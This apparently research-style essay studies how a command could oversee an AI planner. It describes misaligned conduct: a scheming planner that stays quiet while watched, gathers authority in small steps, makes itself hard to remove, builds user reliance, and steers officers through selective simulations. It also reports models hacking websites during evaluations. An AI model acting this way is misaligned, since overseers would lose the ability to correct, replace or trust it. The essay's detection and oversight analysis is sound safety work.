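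Anthropic also admits that a model might decide that getting caught was too risky. It would then never act, or act only in ways that went unnoticed for many months after release, so its record would look just like an aligned model's. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would expect to have seen intermediate failures first. It is also reassured by limited studies of recent models' internal workings. But the expectation of intermediate failures relies on the continuity argument, so it is also weaker after a large jump.

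If a planner never seeks power because it might be caught, the checks are restraining it, and its clean record is partly a result of them. A command that took that record as proof of alignment and dropped the checks would remove the planner's reason for behaving well.

A clean record is also weak evidence unless someone would have noticed misbehavior. The LessWrong post explains that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report repeats the continuity argument for newer models, and that this argument depends on models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees that this is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice if models misbehaved. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites.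 Anthropic found out only through a later review, prompted by events at its rival OpenAI.

How much weight the old records deserve also depends on how far capability has jumped. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was a smaller step than Mythos Preview, which should restore some weight to the continuity argument. But such steps are getting harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report as expressing less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than earlier reports did, because Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer register gains in capability.

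A command will usually see too few planners to learn much from its own records, so it needs outside evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses public sources to look for real incidents of scheming, which might appear in ordinary use before they appear in military systems. A model must be able to scheme before it does, so signs of that ability can appear even earlier. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) treats the ability as a first, though incomplete, warning.

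The delay argument is strongest when a planner's successors do not share its aim, because replacing the planner then ends the attempt. If successive generations share an aim, the early-warning argument is strongest, because clumsier predecessors would probably have given the aim away. A strategic planner that escapes one of these restraints is therefore more exposed to the other. It could escape both if its aim first appeared in a generation already skilled at hiding it and then passed to later ones. A large jump in capability makes that more likely, so after such a jump, a command should give little weight to the old planners' clean records when judging the new one.

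## Authority gained in many small steps

Reviewers who compare each plan with a list could be right to approve each of a hundred plans and still leave the planner with more total authority than they would have agreed to. Kim Lane Scheppele describes the same kind of failure in checklists for governments. In *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism*, Scheppele (2013) uses the word *Frankenstate* for a state whose rulers have combined parts that each exist in some respectable democracy but together make the rulers very hard to remove. An inspector with a checklist looks for elections and a parliament, finds both, and passes the state. Scheppele made the argument again later that year in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate: Why governance checklists do not work* (2013).

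*Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* argues that harm comes from the way rules interact. Its clearest example is the constitution of Germany's Weimar Republic. Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve parliament, with new elections to follow within 60 days. Article 48 allowed the president to declare an emergency, which parliament could cancel. Many constitutions contain both powers, and each would have passed a checklist. But after a dissolution there was no parliament left to cancel an emergency. President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and then declared an emergency, on the advice of his chancellor, Adolf Hitler.

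### Hungary after 2010

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and, under Hungary's electoral rules, just over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change anything in the constitution. Within three years Hungary had a new constitution and more than 400 new laws. According to Scheppele, the government could point to a good reason for almost every change, or to another democracy with a similar rule.

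| Change | Why it looked acceptable | What it did alongside other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral districts that differ in size by up to 25 percent | German law allows the same | Germany's party-list seats correct the imbalance, while Hungary's rules gave the winner extra seats |
| A lower retirement age for judges | It would modernise the courts | It emptied senior posts, which a new judicial office under a Fidesz ally could then fill |
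| A power to move any case to any court | It would reduce backlogs | Politically sensitive cases could go to courts with friendly leaders |
| Long terms and two-thirds votes for posts such as chief prosecutor and head of the audit office | Both usually protect independence | Fidesz alone held two-thirds, so it filled the posts with people who would outlast an election defeat |

The budget rules interacted much as the two Weimar articles had. A three-member Budget Council, chosen by Fidesz and its allies, could veto any budget that added to the national debt, and the law set no deadline for the veto. Parliament had to pass a budget by 31 March. If it missed that date, the president, also a Fidesz choice, could dissolve it. So if another party won an election, the council could veto its budget just before the deadline and the president could force a new election, every year if necessary. Scheppele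 concedes that Fidesz may have created this trap by accident while trying to enforce budget discipline.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, reviewed much of this legislation. It used separate teams for the media, the courts, elections, religious organisations and other subjects, and each team's mandate covered one law at a time. Nobody was responsible for checking whether a law reviewed by one team made a law reviewed by another dangerous. Fidesz had also divided the drafting before the election, giving small pieces of its plan to different law firms, and Scheppele is not sure that the lawyers understood the plan as a whole.

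Dividing the work was only part of the problem. One team followed the constitution and its amendments throughout, but the commission's opinion on the new constitution still objected mainly to the rushed and one-sided drafting and made only a few gentle suggestions about the content. Reviewers who have the whole text can still miss how its parts combine if they judge each part separately.

### Noticing without acting

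The European Parliament soon noticed the combined effect of Hungary's legal changes. Its resolution *Situation of fundamental rights* (2013), passed in July that year, concluded that the "systemic and general trend" of repeated, very fast changes to the country's legal framework was incompatible with the EU's values. Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to respond to the change in the whole system as well as to single breaches of EU law.

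The Commission had been challenging Hungary's laws individually. Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, described two such cases in *Eurocommissaris Reding*, one against the early retirement of judges. The EU's court ruled in November 2012 that the lower retirement age was unjustified discrimination, and Hungary changed the law. But presiding judges could return to their old posts only if the posts were still vacant, and few were. Most of the change in who ran the courts therefore survived, even though the Commission had won its case against this one step.

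Some critics think the EU had enough information to act. Kelemen (2022), in *Europe’s authoritarian cancer*, argues that the EU always had the tools to respond but that its leaders, for political and economic reasons, chose not to use them. IGCC's *Five Questions on How Viktor Orbán Is Testing the EU’s Democratic Core* adds that the Commission feared losing the support of member states, and that the European People's Party, the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, protected Orbán's government until 2021. If these critics are right, a better checklist would have changed little.

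The timing of events weakens this objection to Scheppele. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary’s Narrow Path Back to Democracy* (2026), she says Orbán entrenched most of his changes in the first three years. The European Parliament criticised individual changes from 2011 onwards, but it did not judge the overall trend until those three years were over. Observers who judge steps one by one may not be able to describe their combined effect until it is hard to reverse.

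The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why people who notice a series of small steps may still let it continue. Such a series is usually called *salami tactics*, a phrase often credited to Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's communist leader in the 1940s, who removed his rivals a slice at a time. In Schelling's example, a child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single movement seems to its parents worth a quarrel. Reviewers at a command could face the same problem. If they set a limit in advance on the total authority the planner may gain, they only have to decide whether it has passed that limit, not whether one more small step matters.

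Hungary is better evidence about combinations than about slow gains in authority. Gardbaum's *The Counter-Playbook* describes an abrupt transformation there, with a wholesale assault on the old system immediately after the election, and contrasts it with Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's more gradual approach in Turkey. The EU also had no right to stop a Hungarian law before it took effect, whereas a command can refuse any plan. Reviewers with that right would still face the statistical problem of distinguishing a slow drift from ordinary variation in staff work.

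### Small shifts against ordinary variation

Suppose the logistics command measures its planner's authority by the share of fuel that depots issue without an officer's decision. Each plan adjusts the standing rules, which changes this share. While the planner's duties stay the same, the changes are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1 percentage point. If the planner is gaining authority, the average change rises to 0.3 points per plan. Over 100 plans, that adds about 30 points, enough to raise the share from 20 to 50 percent.

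Reviewers who stop any single plan that raises the share by more than 3 points will probably miss a drift of 0.3 points per plan. Without the drift, a plan exceeds that limit, which is 3 standard deviations, with probability 0.00135, so the chance of at least one alarm in 100 plans is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With the drift, an ordinary fluctuation of more than 2.7 points sets off the alarm. This has probability 0.00347, so the chance of at least one alarm rises to 1 − (1 − 0.00347)¹⁰⁰, or about 29 percent.

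In a cumulative test, a drift of δ per plan adds nδ to the total after n plans. The ordinary fluctuations partly cancel out. For independent changes the variances add, so if each change has standard deviation σ, the total has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. The drift therefore stands out from the noise by

nδ ÷ σ√n = (δ/σ)√n,

which keeps growing as plans accumulate. Here δ/σ is 0.3 and n is 100, so the ratio is 3: a drift of 30 points against noise of 10.

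To keep the chance of a false alarm at 13 percent, reviewers should set the alarm at 11.4 points, which is 1.14 standard deviations of the total. With the drift, the total averages 30 points, so the cumulative test misses the drift only if ordinary fluctuations lower the total by more than 18.6 points, or 1.86 standard deviations. This happens about 3 percent of the time, so the test detects the drift about 97 percent of the time.

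| Plans | Chance of a false alarm, either test | Drift detected plan by plan | Drift detected from the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 8% | 37% |
| 50 | 7% | 16% | 73% |
| 100 | 13% | 29% | 97% |
| 200 | 24% | 50% | over 99% |

Reviewers can check the running total after every plan instead of waiting for the hundredth. More checks mean more chances of a false alarm, so reviewers have to raise the alarm threshold to about 14.7 points to keep the same 13 percent false-alarm rate. They will still detect the drift about 96 percent of the time, on average after roughly 50 plans, when the planner has gained about 15 points.

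Reviewers can also infer more from the absence of an alarm when they look at the total. Over 100 plans, the planner must gain about 54 points before the single-plan alarm has an even chance of going off. The cumulative test, checked once at the end, has an even chance of going off at about 11 points. That threshold grows only with the square root of the number of plans, reaching about 23 points over 400 plans.

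### What the calculation takes for granted

Adding up small gains in authority is easier than finding a way to measure them. The amount of fuel issued without an officer's decision is a usable measure because depots record it. Influence over which options a commander sees is at least as important, but it has no obvious unit.

Adding up separate changes can also miss the interactions that worried Scheppele. Suppose one plan has depots use the planner's figure whenever no officer answers within six hours, and a later plan closes the fuel desk overnight to save staff. The first rule rarely applies while the desk is always open, and the second seems to affect only working hours. Together they give the planner every decision that comes up early in the night. Reviewers who estimate each plan's effect from its own text will record two small changes. They will do better to measure the planner's share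 of decisions from the depots' records after each plan takes effect, because those records reflect the combined effect of all the rules.

Even the records won't show a combination that has not yet had an effect. Hungary's budget trap would have left no trace until a government that Fidesz opposed tried to pass a budget. Scheppele proposes that generalists examine the whole system and ask whether it is self-sustaining, meaning that the next electorate can still choose how it wants to be governed. A command could ask whether its next commander would still be free to decide differently, and work through a few cases, such as a night attack or a sudden change of priorities, to see who would decide what.

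The test also depends on an accurate baseline, because small errors in it add up over many plans, just as small gains do. If honest plans raise the share by 0.1 points on average but reviewers assume zero, the chance of a false alarm after 100 plans rises from 13 to 44 percent. Estimating the baseline from only 100 earlier plans cuts detection from 97 to 84 percent, even if reviewers allow for the uncertainty. A baseline from a period when the planner was already gaining authority at the same rate would be worse, because reviewers would subtract the drift they were looking for and the test would do no better than chance. Records from before the planner was in use are safer, if the work hasn't changed much since.

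Correlated noise makes the drift even harder to detect. A hard winter or a large exercise could push many plans in the same direction, and then the fluctuations no longer cancel. If the correlation between any two plans' changes is just 0.05, the standard deviation of the total over 100 plans is about 24 points instead of 10. Reviewers who keep the line at 11.4 points will get false alarms 32 percent of the time. If they move it to restore the 13 percent rate, they will detect the drift only 53 percent of the time. Recording the season and the tempo of operations with each plan would partly solve this, because analysts could remove the effects of both before adding up the changes.

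Finally, someone has to combine the records from different offices. If four offices each review 25 of the plans and run their own cumulative tests, with the same overall chance of a false alarm, each has a 37 percent chance of detecting the drift, and the chance that at least one does is 84 percent. With ten offices reviewing 10 plans each, the chance that at least one detects it falls to 66 percent. That is still far better than checking plans one at a time, but the office that raised the alarm could show only a fraction of the gain in authority, and most of the others would report nothing unusual.

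### When the growth is legitimate

Even a perfect measurement would show only that authority had moved. Officers tend to give more work to a planner that performs well. If an aligned planner's duties grow by 0.3 points per plan for that reason, the cumulative test will raise an alarm 97 percent of the time, as often as it would for a strategic planner gaining authority at the same rate. An alarm therefore doesn't change the odds that the planner is misaligned.

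Hungary is a recent example of how similar the steps can look. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz and, according to ECPS's *Explaining Hungary’s Paradox*, won 141 of the 199 seats, again more than two-thirds. In July the new parliament voted to remove the country's president early. It also restored a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges. Zaikova's *The Hungarian Parliament has removed the president* reports that this will remove four of the judges, including the court's president. Orbán's Fidesz government had also used a retirement age to remove judges.

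Observers disagreed about the changes. Fidesz accused Tisza of building an autocracy, and Human Rights Watch said the method recalled the Fidesz era, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose term Orbán's government had cut short, thought the changes were justified if they led to a new constitutional order. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, called them perilous but necessary.

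We can better compare the two governments by what a later majority could undo, because a count of officials removed before their terms ended would not distinguish them. The July amendment abolished the Budget Council's veto and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds vote, so an ordinary majority can now change more than before. Tisza could do this only because it had a two-thirds majority itself.

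A command can also ask how easily it could reverse the growth in its planner's duties. The growth is less worrying if a commander could end the new arrangement with a one-line order than if the next plan depends on it. How hard it would be to do without the planner altogether is a separate question.

The command can also separate approved growth in the planner's authority from the rest. If the commander approves in writing a 20-point rise in the planner's share of fuel decisions over the year, reviewers can subtract those 20 points and test any remaining increase. But a generous allowance weakens the test. If the planner's share rises by 30 points, the unexplained 10 fall just below the test's threshold, and reviewers have only a 44 percent chance of detecting them.

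### The same six questions, asked of the total

In a hypothetical year at the logistics command, the planner's share of fuel decisions rises from 20 to 50 percent over 100 plans. Reviewers must answer yes or no to "Does the plan give the planner new permissions?", but nearly every plan changes some rule a little. If they answered yes each time the share rose by a fraction of a point, they would flag about half of an aligned planner's plans. In practice they will ignore changes below some size, which may be reasonable for each plan, and a rise of 0.3 points per plan is likely to be that small.

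At the end of the year, the reviewers could describe the difference between the old arrangement and the new one as if it were a single plan, and apply the six questions to it. A proposal to take 30 percent of the command's fuel decisions away from officers would give the planner new permissions and might well weaken review. The commander would then have to justify or reverse the change. The reviewers would need a reliable description of who decided what a year ago, but no new flags or theory about the planner's motives. Capping the authority each plan grants and giving it an expiry date would limit how much the planner accumulates.

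The commander may decide that the planner should keep its larger role because fuel now arrives on time. That is a proper use of formal authority, and it makes 50 percent the baseline for the next year's test. The command should still keep the original figure on file. If it compares each year only with the one before, a gain of 8 or 9 points a year will usually stay below the test's threshold, even though it adds up to 40 to 45 points over five years.

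## Dependence that appears only later

A commander can revoke a planner's authority with a one-line order only if someone else can still do the planning. The logistics command's fourth question, "Does it make the planner harder to replace?", is meant to protect the commander's ability to do this. But reviewers ask it about one plan at a time, and a planner can become indispensable without that being part of any plan.

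A command can come to depend on the planner even when its plans work exactly as described. Officers who no longer write plans get worse at writing them, and their successors may never learn. Depots and neighbouring units adapt their data and procedures to whatever the planner produces. The command stops paying for its old scheduling software, which nobody has opened for months.

### A year at the logistics command

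Suppose the command tracks the planner's *removal time*, the number of days it would need to restore the same planning output without the planner. This is 5 days at the start, because the officers who used to write the plans are still in their posts, and 60 days a year later.

| Month | What has changed since the last entry | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 5 days |
| 3 | Depots report stock in the planner's format | 14 days |
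| 6 | Two experienced schedulers have moved to other posts | 28 days |
| 9 | The licence for the old scheduling software has lapsed | 45 days |
| 12 | Neighbouring units build their own timetables from the planner's files | 60 days |

The reviewers approved 12 monthly plans in that time and could truthfully have answered no to the fourth question for each one. One plan did include the new stock format, but when the reviewers approved that plan, every depot clerk still knew the old format and could have gone back to it in an afternoon. The personnel office moved the schedulers and the contracts office let the licence lapse, but neither decision was part of a plan. Even if reviewers could have traced the whole increase to the plans, the increase would have averaged less than 5 days a month.

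The losses also make each other worse. Experienced schedulers could manage for a while without the software, and newcomers could learn the job from it. Once the command has lost both, it has to buy a new system and teach people who have never scheduled a convoy to use it.

A cumulative test would detect this rise only if the command directly measured how long removing the planner would take, because the effects written in the plans would not add up to 60 days. Officers' estimates may also be too low if they remember the work as it was when they last did it. A timed exercise without the planner would give a better figure.

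### What the first review leaves out

Economists call the cost of changing suppliers a *switching cost*. A customer is locked in when this cost keeps them with a supplier they would otherwise leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) explains that lock-in gives sellers power over customers who have already bought. Sellers therefore compete hard for new customers, and this early competition sometimes makes up for the weaker competition later. A buyer who expects to be locked in can hold out for a discount, but reviewers who approve a plan have nobody to bargain with. They would also need to know the later switching cost to decide what to ask for.

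A review at the start would show the logistics command losing 5 days if it removed the planner. But the loss depends on when the command removes it. If the loss rises evenly from 5 to 60 days over the first year, and the command is equally likely to remove the planner at the end of any month that year, the average loss is 5 + (55 ÷ 12) × 6.5, or about 35 days, which is seven times the first review's estimate.

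A planner that takes longer to replace can also serve the command worse and still keep its place. Suppose a better planner becomes available and the commander looks one year ahead. If the change would leave the command without usable plans for 5 days, it is worthwhile if the new planner's output is worth at least 5 ÷ 360, or 1.4 percent, more per day. If the gap would last 60 days, the output has to be worth 60 ÷ 305, or about 20 percent, more. If the gap grew from 5 days to 60 over a year, a planner that sacrificed a tenth of its value to the command for some other aim would be worth replacing at the start of the year but not at the end, so it would have gained real authority with no change in its formal authority.

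This weakens the argument that delay restrains a strategic planner. If growing dependence cut the monthly risk of replacement or discovery from 5 to 1 percent after six months, its chance of completing the 14-month route in the earlier example would rise from 49 to 68 percent.

### The F-35's technical data

When the F-35 fighter programme began in the late 1990s, the Pentagon gave contractors most of the responsibility for keeping the aircraft in service. It also chose not to buy technical data, such as the drawings and instructions needed for some repairs. Officials made these choices partly to reduce costs, according to *F-35 Aircraft* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

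By 2023 contractors led 7 of the 12 areas of support for the aircraft. Military trainers could not develop effective courses because much of the data was proprietary, and maintainers at one base told GAO that they did not fully understand the aircraft. They often needed contractors' help with tasks they would otherwise have been qualified to do. Between 2018 and 2020 the estimated lifetime cost of one category of support rose by $68 billion, or 61 percent. Officials attributed the increase to continued reliance on contractor labour.

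The Pentagon had also lost some of its expertise before it made these choices. In testimony quoted in Acquisition Talk's *A plea from the F-35 program manager* (2022), Lieutenant General Eric Fick told Congress that the department had been eliminating thousands of acquisition staff after the 1991 Gulf War and no longer had the intellectual capacity to do this kind of work itself. An organisation without that capacity is also less able to judge what it is giving up.

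Reversing the arrangement has been slow. Congress ordered the military services to take over managing the aircraft's support by October 2027, but GAO says that in March 2026 the Pentagon was aiming to transfer responsibility for technical data by the end of 2028. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the programme's new support strategy needs about $13.7 billion more than planned through 2031. Lock-in accounts for only part of that, because some of the money is needed to make up for years of buying too few spare parts.

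Lock-in is common in defence procurement. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found it in all five programmes examined, though GAO had picked programmes with known data problems. Officials said that a programme has the most leverage over data early on, but some programmes regained leverage later. The Army got a full set of data for a new weapon on its Stryker armoured vehicle by favouring bidders who offered broader data rights, but it still depends on a single contractor to support the original vehicle. A command likewise has its best chance to demand open formats and full documentation when it is choosing a planner or a major upgrade.

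### Removing an AI model from the Pentagon

In March 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its Claude models, the Pentagon ordered commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract eight months earlier. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that staff went back to tools such as Excel for some searches of large datasets. Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

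The Pentagon moved faster than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean article citing the BBC, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. It missed an end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems.

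The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, with rival developers ready to supply replacements. That period doesn't measure how much the removal disrupted work, because staff may stop using a system before they can produce the same work without it. Commanders could learn more from requests for exemptions. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the Pentagon would consider exemptions only for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative, so a list of the requests would show where users believed they could not manage without the model.

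### Skill loss among doctors

The command could not tell from its personnel records that its officers were losing their skills, because their years of experience would keep rising. Skill loss can be measured better in medicine, because doctors examine some patients with AI and others without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The drop of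 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed that winter may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop was 15 points among the five women doctors but only 3 among the 14 men, a difference that could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

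A newer trial, by contrast, found no significant loss in detection among either experienced or inexperienced doctors after a period with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after that period. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The trial also used a different measure of detection and could have missed a small loss.

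In both countries the doctors kept examining patients themselves, whereas the command's officers might not write a plan for a year. The officers could therefore lose more skill than the doctors, but planning is so different from searching for growths on a screen that the Polish figure cannot be used to predict how much. Even if their skills came back with practice, the command would be at its weakest just after removing the planner.

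Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the system is useful. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. A command that recorded only the quality of its approved plans would have no measure of how well its staff plan without AI.

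### Exposure and intent

An aligned planner that saves officers hours of work every day will also become hard to remove, perhaps sooner than a worse one, because people rely most on tools that work. The F-35 programme became dependent on its contractors even though no one was hiding an aim. Host reports in *Contractor-reliant F-35 model a legacy of Total System Performance Responsibility* that Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, traced the arrangement to a well-intentioned reform. A removal time of 60 days therefore measures how much trouble the command would be in if the planner failed or turned out to be misaligned. It is weak evidence about whether the planner is misaligned.

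Repeated choices between equally good plans might say more. Suppose the planner recommends one of two plans on 20 occasions, and each time reviewers judge the plans equally good but one would make the planner harder to remove. An aligned planner with no preference would recommend the more binding plan half the time. Suppose a strategic planner would do so 80 percent of the time. If the planner recommends the more binding plan 16 times out of 20, the result is

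(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) ÷ 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47

times as likely from the strategic planner as from the aligned one. Starting from odds of 1 to 98, as in the earlier example, the odds that the planner is strategic would rise to about 1 to 2.

That calculation holds only if the reviewers are right that the plans were equally good, which they often can't judge when the planner is better at planning than they are. A more binding plan may be better, for instance because a shared data format prevents errors. Suppose it is better in 40 percent of the pairs, and both kinds of planner recommend it in those cases. An aligned planner would then recommend the more binding plan 70 percent of the time overall, and a strategic one 88 percent. Sixteen out of 20 would be about equally likely from either, so reviewers couldn't use that record to tell them apart.

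The planner also writes both options, so the less binding one may look worse only because the planner developed it less fully. A second planner from another developer could draft the alternative, but reviewers would still have to compare the two.

Reviewers could instead compare tasks, without judging individual plans. Suppose delivery records show that the planner has made convoys faster but made no difference to repairs. Officers then have little reason to depend on it for repair schedules. If it still becomes harder to remove from repair scheduling as quickly as from convoy planning, someone should find out why. The reason may simply be that officers prefer to use one system for everything.

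## Influence through human proxies

A planner can gain influence without any change in its own permissions, access or resources if the people who follow its advice become more powerful. Suppose two officers at the logistics command each make 50 of the 100 fuel decisions in a month. One follows the planner's recommendation 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, so the command follows it in 70 decisions. A new plan then gives the first officer 80 of the decisions and the second 20. The command now follows the planner in 82 decisions, although each officer follows its recommendations at the same rate as before.

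Reviewers could honestly answer no to all six questions about that plan, because most of the questions concern what the planner gains, and here the gain goes to an officer. In other cases, the gain might be a promotion or a larger budget. A reviewer who knew how rarely the first officer disagreed with the planner might answer yes to "Does it weaken review?", but the plan would not include that figure. A cumulative test on fuel issued without an officer's decision would also find nothing, since an officer still signs for all of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for this reason that assessors must consider what a system can cause as well as what it has permission to do.

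### Why a commander approves advice she cannot check

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). In its model, a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) must choose one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be so bad for each party that neither would pick a project without knowing more. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

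The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent learns them, she does best to approve the recommendation, because αB is better than nothing and a guess could be disastrous. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

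EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The second term covers the cases where the agent has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose that at the logistics command, the commander's favourite option is worth 100 to her (B = 100) and the planner's favourite is worth 60 (α = 0.6). Suppose also that the planner knows the payoffs 95 percent of the time and the commander 20 percent. The planner knows them when the commander doesn't in 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent, of decisions. It has real authority over those decisions, even though she could overrule any of them. She gets 65.6 on average, compared with 20 if she ignored the planner, so it is reasonable for her to approve its advice unchecked even though its favourites are worth 40 percent less to her than her own.

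The commander gains less by checking when the planner is better informed. Learning the payoffs herself is worth (1 − αe)B, which is 70 if the planner knows them half the time but only 43 if it knows them 95 percent of the time. In the model, the principal responds by checking less, which gives the agent still more real authority. If a strategic planner's clean record persuaded the commander that α was 0.9, checking would seem worth only 14.5 in the 95 percent case.

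Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency have a similar effect. A principal with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and one with a short deadline investigates briefly or not at all. A headquarters in wartime has both problems. Aghion and Tirole also point out that an agent whose project the principal would dislike may have a reason to submit it late, when there is less time to check. Reviewers could therefore note which plans arrive just before a deadline.

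The commander is reduced to rubber-stamping only if she prefers every serious proposal to no project at all. If some would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled those out with evidence she can verify. A workable fallback, such as last month's convoy schedule, would make her refusal more credible.

The agent in this model is a person with interests such as career prospects. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the idea to commercial AI systems. He argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Separating advice from approval therefore provides little protection if the approver knows only what the adviser has provided.

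### How reliance can grow

Aghion and Tirole's basic model covers a single choice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers a long relationship between a person and an AI system that can only give advice. The central quantity is the *influence coefficient*, ε, the share of the person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. Each message changes the coefficient:

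new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message builds it. The factor 1 − ε leaves less room for reliance to grow as the person comes closer to following everything.

Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says, and the adviser's power as how far it can move events from the course they would otherwise take. The main assumption, called Echo, is that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, including carrying on as before. Oberman proves that, under this assumption, a higher ε never increases what the person can guarantee, and often reduces it, whatever the person values.

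The paper's main result concerns an adviser that developers reward for approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The second option lowers approval immediately, but people who rely on the adviser rate its later answers more highly. In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, and each round counts 95 percent as much as the one before. If the adviser sends the message at the start of a 15-round session, the total gain from the 14 later rounds is 0.097, which is less than the loss. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, which is more than the loss. The best policy therefore changes between 15 and 16 rounds, though the adviser's objective is the same in both.

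If the relationship has no end and reliance never fades, Oberman's formulas imply that the same adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47 percent of the time, and then go back to giving its most helpful answers. The adviser would need no hidden aim to do this. A planner trained only to earn good ratings from officers could gain loyal officers in the same way.

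Some obvious checks fail in this model. Verifying a limit on influence only at deployment fails because the conversation later changes ε. Checking how far each message moves the person's behaviour also fails, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was going to do anyway. A cap on ε that the adviser cannot alter limits the loss of guaranteed value, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of earlier steering.

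These results are proofs about a deliberately simple model, not measurements of real users. The model leaves out people who read the advice and form a better plan of their own, as a good staff officer would. It also assumes that reliance raises approval, but officers who depended on a planner might instead become more demanding, which would shrink or remove the incentive.

### Selected truths, lies and alliances

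Officers may advance a planner's aims because the planner gave them true but selective information, because it deceived them, or because they stand to gain from it. Each of these cases leaves different evidence.

Park summarises economic theory on how an adviser can steer decisions by choosing what to disclose. Suppose an officer will extend a contractor's role if doing so is at least 50 percent likely to help, and it helps in 30 cases out of 100. The planner chooses which simulation to run in each case and reports the result in full. The results favour the contractor in all 30 good cases and in 30 of the 70 bad ones. The officer knows these rates, correctly concludes that a favourable result is right half the time, and approves all 60 extensions, whereas a perfect simulation would have led to 30.

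Fact-checkers would find no errors in any of those reports. The evidence would be the choice of simulation and the number of approved extensions that turned out badly. The reviewers could choose the simulation themselves, or have a second adviser argue the other side. According to Park, theory suggests that competing advocates are also selective, but that competition limits this selectivity.

Deception is easier to prove from the records, but an officer may act on a false statement before anyone checks it.

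A planner may gain an ally without persuading anyone or asking for anything. An officer who sees that the planner's proposals keep enlarging their branch has a reason to defend the planner in meetings. The Institute for Security and Technology's list would not cover this officer, because nobody manipulated them. The officer might also sincerely believe that the planner is the best tool available. Reviewers could treat this as an ordinary conflict of interest and ask what an officer's branch stands to gain from each plan the officer supports.

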